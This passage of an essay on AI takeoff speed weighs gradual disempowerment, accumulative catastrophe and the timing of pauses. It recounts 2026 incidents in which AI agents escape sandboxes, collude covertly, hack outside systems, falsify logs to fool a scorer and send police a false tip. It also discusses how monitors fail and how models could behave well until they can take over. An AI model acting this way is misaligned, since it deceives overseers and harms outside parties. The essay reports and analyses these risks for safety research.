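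A hazard rate describes the second story quite well. The hazard of irreversible catastrophe is close to zero as long as society could recover from a mass failure. Once society could no longer recover, the hazard rises to roughly the rate at which large enough shocks occur. If such a shock comes every ten years on average, the hazard is about 0.8 percent a month, and the risk over five years is 39 percent. The vulnerability builds gradually, even though the catastrophe might last only days.

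Christiano has also explained why people couldn't take back the decisions they had handed to AI. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagines that people have delegated work to 100 billion AI workers. By then there is nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers are collectively powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to replace them, even if no single system has a decisive strategic advantage.

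Christiano says that both problems are worse when progress is faster, and that in a fast enough takeoff they would occur inside one AI company instead of across the world. His essay gives reasons to think that a slow takeoff could end in catastrophe, but no reason to think that it would be more dangerous than a fast one.

### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The same trigger might do little damage to a healthier society.

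Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't organise a joint response, partly because citizens no longer trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

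In this account, the collapse becomes irreversible at the very end, when it has gone too far for anyone to rebuild. This is the argument's weakest step. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

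Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each stage needs its own argument. Anyone who shows that AI could cause a global disaster must still explain why attempts to intervene, adapt and rebuild would all fail. People live in many places and under very different conditions, so some would probably survive even an unprecedented disaster. Kasirzadeh's scenario seems plausible as a route to terrible harm but less convincing as a route to a permanent loss of control, unless powerful AI is still operating afterwards, as in Christiano's second story.

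### Gradual disempowerment

Catastrophe could also come without a collapse. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures have always needed human participants. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In their view, only this need has kept large institutions reasonably well aligned with human interests. If AI does the same work better, institutions can grow without looking after people.

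The process would begin with ordinary decisions, such as a company replacing some of its managers because AI decides faster, which forces its competitors to follow. Governments rely on AI for advice, then for drafting laws and enforcing them. AI writes most of what people read and watch. Those who refuse to use it lose out to competitors. Pressure in one area also spreads to others. For example, a state that depends on an automated economy will find it harder to protect human jobs. The early stages needn't involve AI acting independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI. If those teams win but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with people nominally in charge.

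Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to become effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki define the final state more strictly, as one in which people have permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of regaining it. On this definition, delegation alone isn't a catastrophe. A government that lets AI run its tax office can still recover control if some of its staff understand the system and people can use courts and elections to change it. The loss becomes irreversible when the last of these remedies stops working, which could be years after most people stopped using them.

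Davidson gives the best reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People who own companies and land would still receive income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. Rich people would remain the main customers for culture, so AI would have reason to produce what they wanted. This could leave a small elite with nearly all the power, but Davidson doubts that they would lose it too. They might be a few dozen people running a few governments and companies. If their AI were honest, it would warn them that they were losing power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

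Davidson also argues that the gradual scenario requires an intermediate degree of misalignment, because badly misaligned AI will try to seize power and well-aligned AI will help people keep control. This intermediate state would have to last for years while millions of very capable AIs work on alignment, and those AIs would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Davidson thinks a world in which everyone loses power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

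The disagreement depends on whether keeping people in control slows growth temporarily or permanently. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal. One gives AI full control and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 10 percent. After ten years, the careful group's share has fallen from 50 percent to 16 percent. If the careful group instead has to pause for only a month to make its AI trustworthy, and then also grows by 30 percent a year, it keeps more than 49 percent. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires something like the permanent slowdown, while Davidson's hopes fit the short pause.

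Davidson describes a version that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty companies build frontier AI, several blocs of countries compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt the models for sale. AI that wastes some resources on its own pointless projects sells better than AI that doesn't. People come to accept this waste, perhaps because they think AI has a right to its own preferences, and they choose assistants that don't challenge that view. Those who object hold a shrinking share of the economy. This version requires many independent competitors, which a slow takeoff makes more likely.

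Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing scenarios in which harms reinforce one another but people hardly ever push back. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also regulate AI very differently, so a single smooth decline across the world seems unlikely.

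This is a fair objection to how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but a weaker one to their danger. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and by his account Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to prevent revolutions. Resistance could also lead to serious conflict, which Jedlička thinks these scenarios underestimate. Such conflict could save people, but it could also be the crisis during which the dependent society Christiano describes suffers a mass failure.

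### Longer exposure and more developers

A slow takeoff exposes people to dangerous AI for longer, although what they learn during that time can outweigh the added exposure. This exposure would be a stronger objection to a slow takeoff if more developers also entered the field each month.

A slower takeoff would give more governments, companies and criminals time to obtain systems that only one company had at first. Suppose the leading company's closest rivals are two years behind. In a six-month takeoff, they haven't reached near-human AI by the time the leader finishes. In a five-year takeoff, they spend three years running powerful AI of their own, unless the leader pulls further ahead. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

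The chance that every developer is careful falls quickly as the number of developers grows, so the least careful developer matters more than the average one. If each of twenty developers independently has a 95 percent chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all of them do is only 36 percent.

On the other hand, when several companies have AIs at a similar level, the other AIs can help detect and resist a takeover attempt by one of them. If only one company has superhuman AI and it is misaligned, nobody may be able to stop it. Suppose five AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If any misaligned one could cause a catastrophe alone, the risk of catastrophe is 41 percent. That risk falls below 1 percent if a takeover needs at least three misaligned AIs.

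Whether more developers make people safer therefore depends on the type of catastrophe. A balance of power protects well against takeover, because an AI would have to overcome everyone else. It protects much less against an engineered pandemic, which one group might be able to start and the rest might be unable to contain. The protection also depends on the AIs having different flaws. If either all five are misaligned or none is, the risk is 10 percent whether a catastrophe requires one misaligned AI or three, so the balance of power doesn't reduce it. This is why the evidence on shared errors is worrying. Even AIs with different flaws could decide to cooperate against people.

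Dependence on AI can undermine the balance too. If hospitals, banks and power companies in every country use the same few models, a fault in one model could disable them all, and the defenders might need those services to respond. A slow takeoff gives people time to become this dependent, but also to prepare for failures, for instance by using different suppliers and keeping staff who can run essential services by hand. These precautions cost money every year and have no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so businesses under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them.

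### Small steps and clear thresholds

People have sometimes checked whether a single step could cause a global catastrophe before taking it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it wouldn't. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, CERN physicists reviewed whether its collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth, and found no basis for the fear. In both cases, it was obvious when the danger would begin, who was about to cause it and what had to be checked.

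A slow takeoff may never offer a single moment when the danger is obvious. Each new model is only a little more capable than the one before, which people have already used without disaster. A company could keep a promise that no model will be more than 10 percent riskier than its predecessor, and after twenty such increases the risk could still be 6.7 times as high as at the start. Every uneventful release would also make those who had warned about it look alarmist. People tend to stop checking machines that are nearly always right, so they could check models less as the possible consequences of a mistake grew.

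These two examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. Both investigations reached reassuring conclusions, so nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if physicists had put the risk at 2 percent. The physicists also had well-tested theories for calculating the risk. Nobody has an equivalent theory for predicting whether an AI will turn on people, and a company about to set off a fast takeoff might not know it, or might not tell anyone.

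Governments can also create thresholds where there aren't any natural ones. A speed limit is one example, since nothing special happens at 70 miles an hour. A regulator could require an outside review before any company trains AI that passes certain tests, or could set a fixed ceiling on risk, like the monthly limit the AI Futures Project proposes. A fixed ceiling would catch gradual increases in risk that are missed when each model is compared only with the previous one. For dangers that build up across society, Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

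Small steps also help engineers. A model that differs only slightly from the last one is easier to predict, and if it behaves strangely, fewer changes could be responsible. This doesn't help much if companies skip testing a new model because the previous one was fine.

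## What can be learned between one failure and the next

The case for a slow takeoff rests mostly on learning. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, σ, but real learning is less regular, because people discover many of a technology's faults only when something goes wrong. A failure can make later AI safer only if it happens while AI is still too weak for the failure to be fatal. Someone has to notice it and work out why it happened, and a company or government then has to change something. The lesson also has to apply to AI more capable than the system that failed.

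### How speed affects each step

A fast takeoff leaves less time for survivable failures to happen. Suppose AI in a certain range of capability has a revealing but harmless failure once every six months on average. The chance of at least one such failure is 98 percent if AI takes two years to pass through that range, but only 15 percent if it takes one month. The difference would be smaller in practice, since a fast takeoff probably involves many more copies of AI doing more work each month.

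People also need time to notice a failure, explain it and act on it, and AI keeps improving meanwhile. If this takes four months, they apply each lesson to AI that is four months ahead of the system that failed. In a three-year takeoff at constant speed, AI would cover another ninth of the capability index in that time, and people could go through the cycle nine times. In a three-month takeoff, takeoff would end before they finished the first cycle. AI can speed up some of this work, such as searching records, but it probably can't speed up a legislature much.

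Even if takeoff is very slow, people won't learn from weaker AI about failures that can occur only in stronger AI. The forum essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an example from the history of steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes and allegedly crashed into a wall. Inventors had worked with steam pumps for about seventy years, but the pumps were stationary and had never needed brakes.

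### Why a slow takeoff should teach more

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to go well, partly because researchers would have time to study something close to the real threat. This could make their work several times as valuable as work done before takeoff, when researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take and specific work may turn out to be useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about the present. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology.

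Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on public concern. They expect that once the danger looks imminent, society might support safety work at least as strongly as it supports work on climate change, which could mean hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Much of it would happen in parallel, which has some disadvantages compared with projects that build on one another, but they expect the quantity to matter more. A slower takeoff also leaves time for more projects to build on earlier ones.

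Doing hundreds of times as much work on AI safety would improve safety by a smaller factor. If a line of research takes five years regardless of how many people work on it, a four-year takeoff is too short to complete it, no matter how worried the public is. Companies also have to adopt the results, and some scientific ideas, such as plate tectonics, took decades to be accepted.

Concern can also lead to bad decisions. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra describes pressure on companies to stop testing whether their models can hack, which would leave the companies ignorant of what their models can do. Some people in Washington have asked her why companies don't punish models that misbehave. She considers such punishment very dangerous, because punishing models for failing at impossible tasks is part of what drives them to cheat.

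More time would also help people outside the research field. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum essay about when takeoff starts, argues that a later start would let governments adopt AI tools that improve their decisions. It says that wider access to AI could also help people build biological weapons, but concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms. Similar reasoning applies to a longer takeoff, although the AI that spreads during it would be more dangerous.

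### Which research to do first

Although Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a slow takeoff, they advise researchers to prepare mainly for a fast one. Much less safety work would get done in a fast takeoff, so each additional piece of early work would matter more there.

Suppose a slow takeoff would bring 100 times as much safety work as a fast one, and each doubling of the total makes people safer by the same amount. One extra project would then do 100 times as much good in a fast takeoff. Even if a fast takeoff had only a 10 percent chance, preparing for it would be worth about eleven times as much as preparing for a slow one. Preparing for a slow takeoff would be better only if the chance of a fast one fell below about 1 percent, or if the problem were so hard that no feasible amount of early work would help in a fast takeoff.

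The advice applies only to technical research. Strategic choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is, so people making those choices shouldn't assume one is coming. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled on the brain, which would probably be hard to understand and control. That would be bad in a fast takeoff, but such AI might also be less able to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggest it could therefore be the better choice overall.

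Buck Shlegeris argues that safety research differs between fast and slow takeoff. If takeoff is fast, the danger of AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so people who already worry about it will do most of the relevant research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it, as in an ordinary research field. If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems will appear in weaker commercial AI, and companies will put a lot of effort into fixing them. Early researchers then have to predict what companies will do anyway and work on whatever is left.

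Some early safety proposals used existing AI to help people judge the answers of newer AI. Shlegeris came to think that companies would obviously do the simple version of this without being told. The early theorists contributed by working out how far such methods could go.

One objection is that companies mostly fix the problems their customers can see. Users complain about a social media feed full of clickbait, and the company changes what it measures, but a feed that only shows people opinions they already hold may look fine to each of them. Training that removes visible faults could likewise leave AI with faults nobody notices, and then even a slow takeoff would not make the danger more obvious. It therefore seems sensible for early researchers to concentrate on hidden failures, which fits Shlegeris's advice to look for what companies will neglect.

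### Noticing: the incidents of 2026

Several failures in the summer of 2026 tested how quickly companies learn. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped an environment that the company had tried to seal off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

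OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team's repair of the affected system incidentally deleted the messages. The leaders of the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so they let testing resume, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company disclosed that its models were responsible.

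That disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began a review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

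| | First sign or event | Company recognised the problem | Delay | Public explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Late May | 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks | 26 August |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April (earliest) | 24 July | About 3 months | 30 July, revised in September |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About 7 months | September (preliminary) |

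OpenAI took about three months to publish a full explanation after the first sign of the failure. In Gan's accelerating scenario, AI moves from the midpoint of the capability index to the top in that time. If a similar failure began as AI passed the midpoint, the full explanation would come at about the end of the takeoff.

A company can also take time to tell the people affected by a failure. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July an Anthropic model practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

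These delays could be shortened. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve the software. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records, using its own model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. People could hardly have read 9.2 million records, so AI may make it much faster to notice failures.

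### Understanding what went wrong

The early explanations were partly wrong at both companies. Cotra and two other outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. Cotra began the work believing that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. In fact, the agents already had a way to get the answers and mostly wanted to fool the software they thought would check how they had got them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, had been repeating the same mistake since the attack.

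The investigators also learned on their second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators studied contained false commands. A slightly shorter investigation might have missed this.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis too. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It then reran one of the models from various points in the incident, each time with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they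 believed.

A company in the middle of a fast takeoff might have to act on its first diagnosis. Anthropic's July account gave it good reason to fix the network settings, but less reason to change how it trains its models. Learning from a failure also takes access to the model and to information about what happened. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack. Cotra considers this a loss to science, since researchers could have run experiments on it under better security. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed to information that OpenAI had still not disclosed, which other companies therefore can't learn from.

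### What companies and governments changed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It now requires that the reasoning of sufficiently capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, because most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

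Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists similar changes. The company paused some tests and some training, built software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked outside testers to check that every task can be solved. It later also delayed training its next model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping development altogether.

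Both companies made substantial changes within about six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, but they had missed earlier chances. Anthropic had already described milder versions of both kinds of misbehaviour in reports on previous models, and this didn't prevent the more serious cases. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, the model in its most worrying case, and one of them had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. This training was the right remedy, but Anthropic had only weak evidence that it worked, because its tests showed only a small difference in alignment between the versions. It also had a commercial reason to prefer the other version, which its employees found much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers this a mistake.

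Speed had made such mistakes more likely even before the incidents. Developers train models on many practice tasks, some of which accidentally reward cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it paused changes to the tasks for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than a tenth of those in use as faulty. AI could presumably help check the tasks, but it also helps produce them.

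Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would also make companies report incidents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*). In September, two more members introduced a bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI.

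Apart from the voluntary White House Accord, these efforts had produced few new obligations by the end of the year. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on AI safety on 19 November. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) described House Democrats as still planning investigations and new rules on 2 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing law. These events support Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expectation that concern would spread as the danger became visible, but the delay suggests that legislation would contribute little in a takeoff of a few months.

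### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic tested whether its later models would repeat what Mythos 5 had done. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. In other tests, which models could complete only by probing or breaking out of their environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so 59 percent of the time, Opus 5 tried 15 percent of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

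This supports only limited conclusions. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had rates of 21 and 22 percent on the first test, so Mythos 5 may simply have been unusually bad. The improvement also can't have come mainly from studying the incidents, because Anthropic says it wasn't closely tracking this kind of biased reasoning until it investigated them. It credits training changes made for other reasons. Anthropic has better evidence that the training helps. When it gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, that version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the finished model.

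All these models have broadly similar abilities, and none could have taken over the world. The tests therefore provide some evidence that a lesson can carry over from one model to the next, but almost no evidence that it would carry over to AI far beyond human ability. Anthropic expects auditing to get harder as models improve, because the models may recognise tests, evade monitors, or act in ways too sophisticated to simulate.

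### AI that behaves well until failure is final

The main objection to relying on experience, from the argument about critical tries, is that the most dangerous AI may behave well until it can win. The steam-engine essay adds that this could happen even if engineers could easily fix the AI's faults given time to tinker. The AI would pass the tests that caught its predecessor and escape before engineers had fixed it.

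Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack might be the clearest warning people ever get. The agents could do complicated work but hardly tried to hide it from humans. When they falsified records, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Later AI may pay more attention to the people watching it, and an AI that quietly took over part of its own company's computers might never cause a public incident. In August, Cotra expected AI to be able to do this within about six months.

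Fixing visible failures can make hidden ones more likely. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs and a monitor catches 90 of them. If the company discards those 90 and trains on the rest, it rewards only the cheating that its monitor misses. Similarly, a company that retires a misbehaving model and tries a slightly different training method may end up with a method that only hides the faults. Cotra recommends fixing the faulty tasks and going back to a version of the model from before it learned to cheat. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it threw away three days of training. A company in a hurry would be more tempted to discard the bad runs and continue.

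Monitors can also fail in the same way as the models they watch. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions.

A reader of the steam-engine essay replied that new faults could appear at any step, but that fatal ones needn't be likely at every step, especially if the last few went well. This argument is less convincing if the AI is waiting for its chance.

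There is some evidence that current models aren't waiting in this way. In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed from its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. An AI trying to pass tests until it could seize power should behave best when it suspects a test. But this is weak evidence about later models, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it is really doing.

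A better reply is that researchers needn't wait for AI to fail on its own. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 percent of runs, while the company's released models never did. The experiment helps researchers understand a cause of misbehaviour, which could be more useful than a fix for one fault, because later models will probably learn from similar tasks. But it can't show that removing the cheating would make a far more capable AI safe.

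Some lessons are about people, and these may carry over more easily. A clear rule about who can stop a training run is useful however intelligent the model is, as long as something alerts that person in time.

Companies also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Cotra pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if people check everything the AI does, they slow the research down, but if they don't, they may give it the power to take over. The faster the takeoff, the more the delay from checking matters.

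### How much a month of research is worth

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and Gan's 8.3 percent figure is based on guesses about regulation. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, but gives no number.

The available test results don't show how much people learn between failures. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation fell by 60 percent, but from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 it rose by more than half. Whether the results suggest progress therefore depends on the starting model, and neither comparison separates the effect of safety research from the effect of greater capability.

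Researchers could more reliably measure parts of the process, such as how long companies take to notice incidents or how often monitors catch harmful actions that testers have planted. METR has begun to offer companies tests of their monitors. To convert such results into a monthly reduction in the chance of AI takeover, researchers would still have to judge how AI behaves when it is strong enough to take over.

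## Where in a takeoff extra time is worth most

How much a month of safety research achieves also depends on when in the takeoff it comes. Late in a takeoff, researchers can study more capable AI and use it in their work. But more capable AI is also more dangerous, so each month carries more risk. Two takeoffs of equal length can therefore differ a lot in risk, depending on whether most of the time passes with weak or strong AI.

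### The value of an early month

As before, a month's pause lowers the total risk if learning removes more hazard than waiting adds. The table below applies this test to Gan's 18-month takeoff, which carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. In this calculation, safety research continues at its usual rate during the pause, and AI then follows the path it would have taken without one.

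| Month when the pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Hazard a month's learning removes | Hazard a month's waiting adds | Total risk after a 12-month pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 40% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | 90% |

The knowledge gained in a year multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. For a pause at the start, that alone would cut the risk from 75 to 39 percent. Gan fitted the learning rate to the 40 percent in the first row, so the comparison between rows is more informative than that figure. A pause at month 15 comes too late to reduce the quarter of the hazard that people have already lived through, and the AI present during the pause is over twenty times as dangerous as it was at the start.

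A pause at month 17 makes things worse because the company keeps running very dangerous AI for a year. A sensible company would switch that AI off and go back to an older model, but Gan's pauses don't include that option. Late pauses would look considerably better if companies could be trusted to do this.

How late a pause remains worthwhile also depends on what a company does with the computing power it frees up. If all of it goes to customers, learning slows to half its usual rate, and pausing stops being worthwhile shortly before month 15. If the share that went to capability research goes to safety research instead, learning runs at 2.16 times its usual rate, and pausing remains worthwhile until almost month 17.

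### Hurrying early to avoid an overhang

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest path is for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. A later arrival followed by an equally slow takeoff would give people more time overall, but Altman claimed that a later start makes a fast takeoff more likely. The main reason is the possibility of an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that allows a sudden jump in capability.

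Suppose a government bans training runs larger than today's for two years, but factories keep making chips. If companies' computing power doubles every six months, they could train a model with sixteen times the computing power of today's largest as soon as the ban ends. Without the ban, they would have reached that scale in four doublings, and people would have had time to test and use AI at each stage. A company that always uses all its chips can scale up only as fast as it gets new ones.

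Overhangs can also consist of money or ideas. The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 may be a small example, if the company was applying two years of accumulated research at once.

Supporters of Altman's view add that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems, legislators usually respond to technology that already exists, and the public learns to cope with AI partly by using it. Supporters also think companies will find it easier to agree on a slowdown while there are only a few of them.

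Suppose better algorithms and more computing power contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops only the work on algorithms. Afterward, the extra chips let companies quickly make up three months of the lost progress. People gain six months with today's AI and lose three months with stronger AI, so the pause is worthwhile unless a month with stronger AI is worth more than twice as much as a month with today's.

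The most serious objection to hurrying is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Its speed depends mostly on the technology, and companies have more control over when it starts. If takeoff is fast mainly because AI automates AI research, using up spare chips in advance removes only a minor cause of sudden progress. Hurrying would then make the same fast takeoff happen sooner and give people less time to prepare. Companies did expand their computing power very quickly after 2023, and many forecasters still expect a takeoff of a year or two. We can't observe what would have happened otherwise, but there is little sign that hurrying has made a slow takeoff more likely.

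An overhang might even reduce the risk. Gan considers a company that pauses for a year at the start of takeoff, learns nothing about safety, and then resumes with all the chips it has accumulated. Waiting adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, because early AI isn't very dangerous. The company then crosses the more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.20 because people spend less time at each level. The probability of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points. If the pause starts after about month 13, it raises the probability instead.

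This result assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, catching up after a pause could add more risk than it removes, as people who fear an overhang expect. The AI Futures Project worries most about this under an international agreement that lasts years. Unused chips would pile up, and if the agreement collapsed, the resulting takeoff could be very fast. The project thinks the problem is smaller for a slowdown in one country, which would probably last a year at most.

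Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to pacing because governments can adjust the speed as they go. Pacing leaves less of a backlog if companies keep releasing somewhat better models throughout, but it can still create an overhang if they use only a small part of a growing stock of chips for research.

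### Bostrom's late pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also favours moving quickly at first, but for a different reason. In many of the cases he models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would do their final safety work on the actual system instead of a weaker predecessor, and people wouldn't have to wait long for its benefits.

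Bostrom's case for hurrying rests largely on a person-affecting moral view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it. If launching it has probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 percent.

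This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because people needn't wait long if it improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves at all.

A rough calculation shows how much the premise matters. In Binder's model, described earlier, humanity as a whole faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1 percent. The person-affecting view also counts ordinary deaths as background risk. With a constant death rate, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best time for existing people to launch is when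 that risk reaches about 20 percent. If it is 20 percent today, they should launch at once, while humanity as a whole should wait nearly thirty years.

The constant death rate probably overstates the harm of waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, since most people are not yet old. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and people starting from a 20 percent risk should wait around ten years. Bostrom's approach still gives a much shorter delay than one that counts future generations, but it doesn't necessarily justify accepting a large risk now.

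Bostrom's late pause also depends on AI being fairly safe before deployment. A company can study a system in the laboratory at little risk if most of the danger comes from releasing it, but not if the system could escape or criminals could steal it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training, which suggests that an undeployed system isn't always contained. In Gan's scenario, state hazard at the end of takeoff is about 0.6 a month, so pausing then for even a few weeks would be extremely risky.

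Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by creating an overhang. Given what he wants a pause to achieve, another danger would be stopping for several months without improving either the system or the means of containing it.

### If research gets better with better AI

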